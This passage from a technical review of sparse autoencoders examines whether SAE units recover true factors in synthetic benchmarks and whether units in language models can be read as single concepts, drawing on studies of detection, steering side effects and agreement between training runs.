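The large number of active units may explain why these SAEs showed little absorption. With half the pairs nested and λ = 0.01, about 122 of the 256 units were active on a typical input, counting extremely weak activations, although only about six factors were. Absorption saves active units, but these SAEs were nowhere near sparse enough for that to matter much. They are closer to the SAEs with too many active units in *Sparse but Wrong*. Merging would also have saved little because a nested factor accompanied its partner in only one of 32 cases, compared with one in five in Chanin and colleagues' experiment. Adding units brought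 the largest improvement in matched factors.

Plascencia lists several other ways the experiment differs from the two-factor proof. The proof assumes that each input gets the best possible sparse description, whereas a real SAE must compute its units in one step with a simple encoder. The experiment also used 256 factors instead of two, and a finite data set. It can't separate these causes from a failure of the optimiser, so it doesn't show that training missed the best solution to its own objective. However, doubling the training length for the combination with the highest median cosine raised that cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

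Ten combinations are a small part of the grid, and nine of them have 256 units. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate in any one combination could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Pooling all 200 fits lowers that limit to 1.5 per cent but treats very different settings as if they were the same. All the fits also used the same set of true directions, so the 20 random starts test only the starting point. Nesting made factors rarer as well as dependent, so the small differences along that axis have no clear cause.

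Plascencia also ran all 165 combinations with the optimiser that most SAE researchers use, which was about 64 times faster than the specified one. None of these 3,300 fits produced a full recovery or a merged unit, and no combination matched more than 4.6 per cent of the factors on average. Full recovery was impossible in a third of the fits, which had only 128 units for 256 factors. These results make it much less likely that the ten original combinations were an unlucky choice. But the runs cover only one type of SAE and one set of directions, and other synthetic tests have given much better results.

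### A larger and more realistic test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, about 34 of which are active at a time. Two-thirds of the factors belong to hierarchies, in which a specific factor occurs only with a more general one. The factors are also randomly correlated. The SAEs have 4,096 units, fewer than the number of factors, because this is probably also true of SAEs for language models.

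The researchers treated each unit as a detector for the factor whose direction it matched best. They scored each detector with F1, which is close to 1 only if the unit finds nearly all cases of its factor and has few false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Classifiers trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common factors. Each factor's direction has an average cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so 34 active factors are far more than Donoho and Elad's theorem covers. The classifiers show that the common factors can still be read from the activations.

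Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, since the data satisfy the assumption that factors are linear directions. The comparison supports this only in part, because the SAEs had a quarter as many units as factors. They could not have recovered every factor, and hedging is the expected result. The classifiers also had labels, which the SAEs did not. The test does show that current SAEs can fail to recover the factors even when the linear assumption holds exactly.

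The highest F1 came from Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstruct each activation several times, first with a small group of units and then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. A general unit in the smallest group can't leave a gap for a more specific unit to fill, because the specific unit may not be in that group. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that such an SAE recovered a small tree of known factors, while an ordinary one showed absorption. However, the smallest group is a narrow SAE, so this design may replace some absorption with hedging.

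Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. The best reconstructions came from SAEs that choose their units one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, but these had low F1 and MCC scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between the true directions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the factors less well.

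Stronger correlation between the factors improved the reconstructions of most SAEs and slightly lowered F1, as expected if units blend correlated factors. MCC showed no clear trend. Correlation had a much smaller effect than in the model with five factors, probably because the hierarchies and overlapping directions already caused most of the mixing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial activations to check whether common scores for language-model SAEs track how well the SAEs recover known factors.

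## Can a unit in a language model be read as a single concept?

Real language models don't come with a list of true factors to compare each unit against, as the tests with artificial activations did. So researchers usually look at the texts that activate a unit most strongly, or have another model do so, and then give the unit a label such as "positive sentiment". In models with up to about 9 billion parameters, these labels are often roughly right about what activates a unit, but they are much less reliable for predicting what happens when someone changes it.

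### What a label can mean

Labeling a unit with a concept can mean any of three claims. The first is detection, meaning that the unit is active when the concept is present and inactive when it is absent. The second is purity, meaning that the unit responds only to this concept. The third is control, meaning that changing the unit changes this concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts unchanged.

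Suppose a unit computes z₂ + 0.5z₃, where z₂ is positive sentiment, z₃ is scientific content, and both have variance 1. The unit's correlation with sentiment is 0.99 in a collection of texts where the two factors have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.87 in a collection where their correlation is −0.5. The unit doesn't represent sentiment alone in either collection, because its leak coefficient is 0.5 in both, but the high correlation in the first makes this hard to notice.

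Predictions can be poor even when the correlation is 0.87. If someone fits a rule for predicting sentiment from the unit in the first collection and then applies it to the second, the average squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.33, about 15 times as much. The unit can therefore pass a test as a detector of "positive sentiment" on one data set and do badly on another, even though the model has not changed.

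How cleanly a unit controls one concept also depends on what the other units compute. If a second unit computes z₃ + 0.5z₂, raising the first by 1 while holding the second fixed raises sentiment by 1.33 and lowers scientific content by 0.67. If the second unit computes z₃ alone, raising the first while holding the second fixed changes only sentiment, even though the first unit mixes both factors. Raising the second while holding the first fixed changes both, as with temperature and current earlier.

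### Four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested detection and control on concepts they chose themselves. They used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations. For comparison, they trained linear probes using the labels.

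To make two concepts correlate, they included extra sentences that were both positive and about science. For each concept value, they chose the unit with the highest correlation in the training sentences, then measured its correlation again in 1,007 test sentences where the concepts were independent. A unit that seems to detect positive sentiment only because it detects science won't correlate with positive sentiment in the test sentences. This avoids the inflated scores that correlated factors usually cause.

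The probes' scores stayed level up to a training correlation of 0.5 and then declined, though they remained the best until 0.9. The scores of SpADE, a type of SAE whose units respond to an activation's distance from a learned point, also stayed level up to 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) showed no decline at any correlation tested. The correlations tested were 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the probes and SpADE could have started to decline anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

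### Learning from differences

Ordinary SAEs have no identifiability theorem, but *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* proves one for SSAEs. An SSAE represents the difference between the activations of two texts. If one text describes a pretty pink round matte frame and the other an ugly grey round metallic one, the shape and the object cancel out, so only the three concepts that changed need units. The SSAE is trained to represent the differences across all pairs of texts with as few active units as possible.

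If concepts sometimes change separately, representing each with its own unit requires fewer active units than representing mixtures of them. Suppose A changes alone in half of the pairs and B changes alone in the other half. With one unit for A and another for B, only one unit is active per pair, while units for A + B and A − B are both active in every pair. If A and B always changed together, either choice would require two active units, and the theorem would guarantee recovering A and B only as a block.

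The guarantee of permutation recovery has four main assumptions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that change within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than the activations have dimensions.
- The changes are varied enough to cover every combination of these concepts, and for any two of them, some pairs change one but not the other. This is essentially the condition that Bing and colleagues need for interventions on several factors at once.
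- The sizes of the changes vary continuously. If A and B always changed together by the same amount, A − B would always be zero, and a mixture would be sparser than the truth.

The method allows concepts to be correlated, so it suits Mueller and colleagues' test. But if the correlation of 1 in that test was complete, positive sentiment and science always changed together, which violates the third assumption. In that case, the theory can't predict the method's stable score at that correlation, although they say it does.

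The way they generated the sentences may explain the result. They say sentiment remained evenly distributed outside the science domain. If every science sentence is positive, a third of the others are positive, and the four domains are equally common, the correlation is only 0.58, and many pairs change one concept without the other. They also say they matched each requested correlation as closely as possible, so the data may not have quite reached the stated levels.

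Real SSAEs depart from the theorem in other ways. Training uses an L1 penalty instead of counting active units, and there are usually many more units than changing concepts. Tense and voice have only two values each, so their changes aren't continuous, though a weaker technical condition may cover such cases.

In the SSAE paper's own tests on Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE's advantage was largest on a small set of word pairs with two correlated concepts, where it had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs and 0.77 for a linear probe. On four collections of real texts, it beat the best ordinary SAE by only 0.01 to 0.07, and the probe did better on all four. This is consistent with the SSAE's assumptions holding well for carefully chosen word pairs but less well for longer texts.

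### Many units for one concept

None of the methods in Mueller and colleagues' test had an ideal MCC. To find out why, they computed DCI-D and its companion score, completeness, which is high when each concept depends on only one unit. DCI-D was high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. A simple classifier could recover the concepts almost perfectly from all the units together, but its performance generally didn't level off until it had about ten units per concept. With the standard SAE, it was still improving at 50 units.

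In terms of the grids from the first section, most rows have one star, but the columns have many. The main problem here was feature splitting rather than mixing.

When a concept is split across several units, each unit can be pure and still detect the concept poorly. Suppose half of all sentences are in the present tense, and each of ten units fires on a different tenth of those sentences and on nothing else. Every unit is pure, and the ten together detect the present tense without error. Yet each unit has a correlation of only 0.23 with the present tense, because it misses nine cases in ten. Anyone who reads one of these units as "present tense" will wrongly conclude that most present-tense sentences are not in the present tense.

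The high DCI-D score should be interpreted with some caution, because the score can rise even for linear mixtures when there are many more units than factors. But the models' original neurons also greatly outnumber the four concepts and scored lower, so the surplus of units alone doesn't explain the difference.

### What changes when a unit changes

These scores suggest that changing a unit should affect only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering, which means setting a unit's activation to a chosen value and observing how the output changes. For each concept value, they set the best unit to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used linear probes at the model's final layer to measure how much every concept had changed.

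The selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept value by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts. At a score of 1, the intended change equals the sum of the unwanted ones. The table gives the averages, with the best concept in brackets.

| Type of SAE | Training correlation | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
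| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the unwanted changes total about 3.4 times the intended one. Average selectivity is below 1 in every row. A related score, which compares a concept's response to its own unit with its response to the other concepts' units, averaged between 0.23 and 0.76.

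The selectivity score is rather strict because it adds up seven to nine unwanted changes and counts a shift from present to past tense twice, once for each value. At a score of 0.29, a typical unwanted change is therefore a little less than half as large as the intended one, and at 0.84 it is about a sixth as large. Setting a unit to five times its maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text would never produce, which may itself cause some of the side effects.

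More correlation in the training data didn't consistently make steering less selective. SSAEs were less selective than Top-K SAEs in all four comparisons, even though only SSAEs have an identifiability guarantee. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the SSAEs worked on the final layer and the others on a middle layer. Still, recovering the concepts well evidently didn't ensure selective control.

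One possible explanation is that the best unit for detecting a concept is the wrong one for changing it. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found almost no overlap between units that detect a concept in the input and units that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with units chosen for their estimated effect on the output. These units had larger effects but were slightly less selective.

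They also tested whether the units interfere with one another by comparing the effect of changing two units at once with the sum of the effects of changing each separately. The sum predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so there was little sign of interference. But units can have additive effects without being selective. If one unit raises sentiment by 2 and science by 1, and another raises sentiment by 1 and science by 2, then changing both raises each concept by 3, as the sum predicts, although neither unit is selective. For the SSAEs, additivity is almost guaranteed, because a linear probe at the same layer responds additively to any added vectors.

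The experiment covers only four categorical concepts in generated sentences, so we can't infer from it how often labels fail in practice. But testing the concepts together was essential to finding the side effects, which most steering studies would have missed because they measure only the target concept.

### Swapping one city for another

*RAVEL*, an earlier benchmark (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tests control without forcing a unit to an extreme value. The researchers give the model a prompt about Paris and replace part of its activation with the value that part has for Tokyo. If they have found the part that represents the continent, the model should now output Asia as the continent of Paris but still output French as the language spoken there. The final score is the average of the share of swaps that change the intended attribute and the share of cases in which the other attributes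 stay the same.

On Llama2-7B, with entities that weren't in the training data, an SAE scored 48.6 per cent. The best method, which learned from examples of the desired changes and non-changes, scored 60.1 per cent, and replacing the entire activation scored 40.5 per cent. A swap that changed nothing would score about 50 per cent, slightly more than the SAE, because it would average 0 per cent for changing the intended attribute and about 100 per cent for preserving the others. The SAE's low score may be partly due to its imperfect reconstruction of the activations, which can damage attributes that should stay the same.

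All five methods that used labels or examples had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but they could separate language from continent. Because such different methods had trouble with the same pairs, the model itself probably represents the attributes in each pair together.

### Agreement between training runs

Most concepts in a language model have no labels, so researchers also check whether separately trained SAEs find the same units. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compute MCC between the directions of two SAEs rather than between an SAE and the true factors. Top-K SAEs trained on Pythia-160M reached an MCC of 0.80. Agreement averaged 0.96 for the most frequent units and 0.51 for the rarest.

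Units with similar directions also tended to get similar explanations. Song and colleagues used an automated pipeline to write an explanation for each unit, then had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched units were. The average rating was 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which made up about 83 per cent of all pairs, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

On artificial data, agreement between runs tracked agreement with the true factors. With as many units as factors, both were about 0.97 for Top-K SAEs. With twice as many units as factors, the runs matched the true factors at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because different runs could learn different good units for the same factor. With a tenth as many units as factors, the runs matched the true factors at 0.75 and each other at 0.60. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as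 a practical lower bound on how well the SAEs have recovered the true factors.

This bound can fail when one factor occurs only together with another. In the previous section's absorption example, two runs that both learn the absorbed pair agree perfectly with each other, but their MCC with the true directions is only 0.85. The artificial factors that Song and colleagues describe include no such hierarchies.

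Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that units which differ from run to run often span the same lower-dimensional space in each run. This resembles block recovery, because the group is stable although its individual units aren't. The paper also notes that automatic labelling can produce plausible explanations even for random features, so a convincing label doesn't show that another run would find the same unit.

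Matching units by their directions can also overlook differences in their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of editing matched units in the vision model DINOv2. The share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11, but it is still an open question whether the units in such a pair should also have the same label.

### Newer evidence on detection

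*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) suggests that some common tests make labels look better than they are. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the units with the largest share of the total activation were harder to interpret and more often redundant than others. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of units supplied 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input. A score that counts all units equally therefore gives too little weight to those that contribute most to the activation.

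They also describe a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only one token in 10,000. About 90 per cent of random samples of 1,000 tokens would contain none that activate it. With such a sample, whether the label "Socrates" passed or failed would not depend on the unit's response to Los Angeles.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether units keep detecting a concept when the text becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the units that fire on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it. On artificial data, wide enough SAEs behaved this way. In Gemma 3 language models, adding an adjective switched off many units, even when it hardly changed the description of the object for a human reader. Absorption could produce this pattern if a more specific unit took over, but so could a change in how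 the model represents the noun.

*The Grounding Gap (2026)* gives a milder example from Gemma 3 4B, using the units that correlated best with categories such as social or sensory meaning. Increasing each unit's activation made the model produce between 1.7 and 14.7 per cent more properties from the intended category. Yet some of the units also fired on words outside their category, so their labels were useful but too narrow.

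### Newer evidence on control

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether a unit has the same effect across contexts. They removed the same unit from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few units pushed these scores in a consistent direction.

Units tied to facts, such as the country a city is in, usually had effects that varied in several directions but still followed a pattern. Units involved in operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had much more scattered effects. A unit that helps to copy a word should favour a different word in every prompt, so its function can stay the same while its effect on the output changes. The label "helps to copy" may therefore describe such a unit well, but it isn't enough to predict which word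 will become more likely.

The same experiment shows how widely a model can spread one attribute. Hoang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of units that could transfer a city's country from one prompt to another. The search selected 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 units in a standard SAE, about a fifth, and 2,828 units in a Top-K SAE. Reading any one of these units as "country" would leave out nearly all of the representation.

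The side effects of steering a unit are partly predictable. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 units in each of four models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. Properties measured beforehand, such as how crowded the directions around a unit are, helped predict how consistent its effects would be and how much steering it would disturb other units. Choosing units by these predictions gave cleaner steering in new contexts, but the benefit varied by model. In GPT-2-small, the chosen units were more consistent and less disruptive. In Llama-3.1-8B they were less disruptive but not more consistent, and in Gemma-2-2B the improvement was partial. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another.

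*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. One of the newer methods made the target concept much more prominent in both models, with composite side-effect scores of 0.11 and 0.12, so there was no sign that control was cleaner in the larger model. Across the full range of side effects, no method that changes activations was clearly better than asking for the concept in the prompt.

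These models are small by the standards of 2026, and two sizes from one family can't establish a trend. The studies also use different SAEs and measures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and concluded that such differences make it hard to judge how effective SAEs are overall.

### When a mixed unit is good enough

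Many uses of a unit don't require it to represent only one concept. A classifier that uses all the units can often undo the mixing, as in the nearly perfect recovery of Mueller and colleagues' concepts. A single mixed unit can also predict its concept well as long as the correlations between concepts stay the same. For example, the unit z₂ + 0.5z₃ detects sentiment very well within the first collection of texts.

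Mixed units can also help researchers discover new concepts. If researchers already know which concept they want, Mueller and colleagues recommend training a probe with labels, which works better. But researchers can't label a concept they haven't thought of. They can get the idea for one from an SAE unit, then collect examples and test it, so the unit doesn't have to be pure.

Song and colleagues argue that SAE units are more useful if other researchers can reproduce them, even on the view that the units are just a convenient way to divide up a model's activations and that no unique set of true units exists. This is a good argument for checking agreement between runs, but a reproducible unit that mixes concepts can still mislead anyone who uses it to change only one of them.

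A deeper objection is that the list of true concepts depends on the level of description, as in the voltmeter example. Zhang and Wang point out that an SAE with fewer units than concepts must leave some out or combine them, while one with more units than concepts must duplicate some or leave units unused. But nobody knows the right number of concepts for a layer of a language model, and different purposes may call for different numbers. In *RAVEL*, for example, a unit that changes both country and language is mixed if they count as two concepts, but it might be pure if the concept is something like national culture.

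This objection applies mainly to concepts that are closely connected in the world. It's much less convincing for tense and sentiment, which were independent in Mueller and colleagues' test sentences and have no obvious shared meaning. If someone steers a unit labelled "positive sentiment" and the model also switches to the past tense, that switch is still a side effect, even if the unit is given a broader label.
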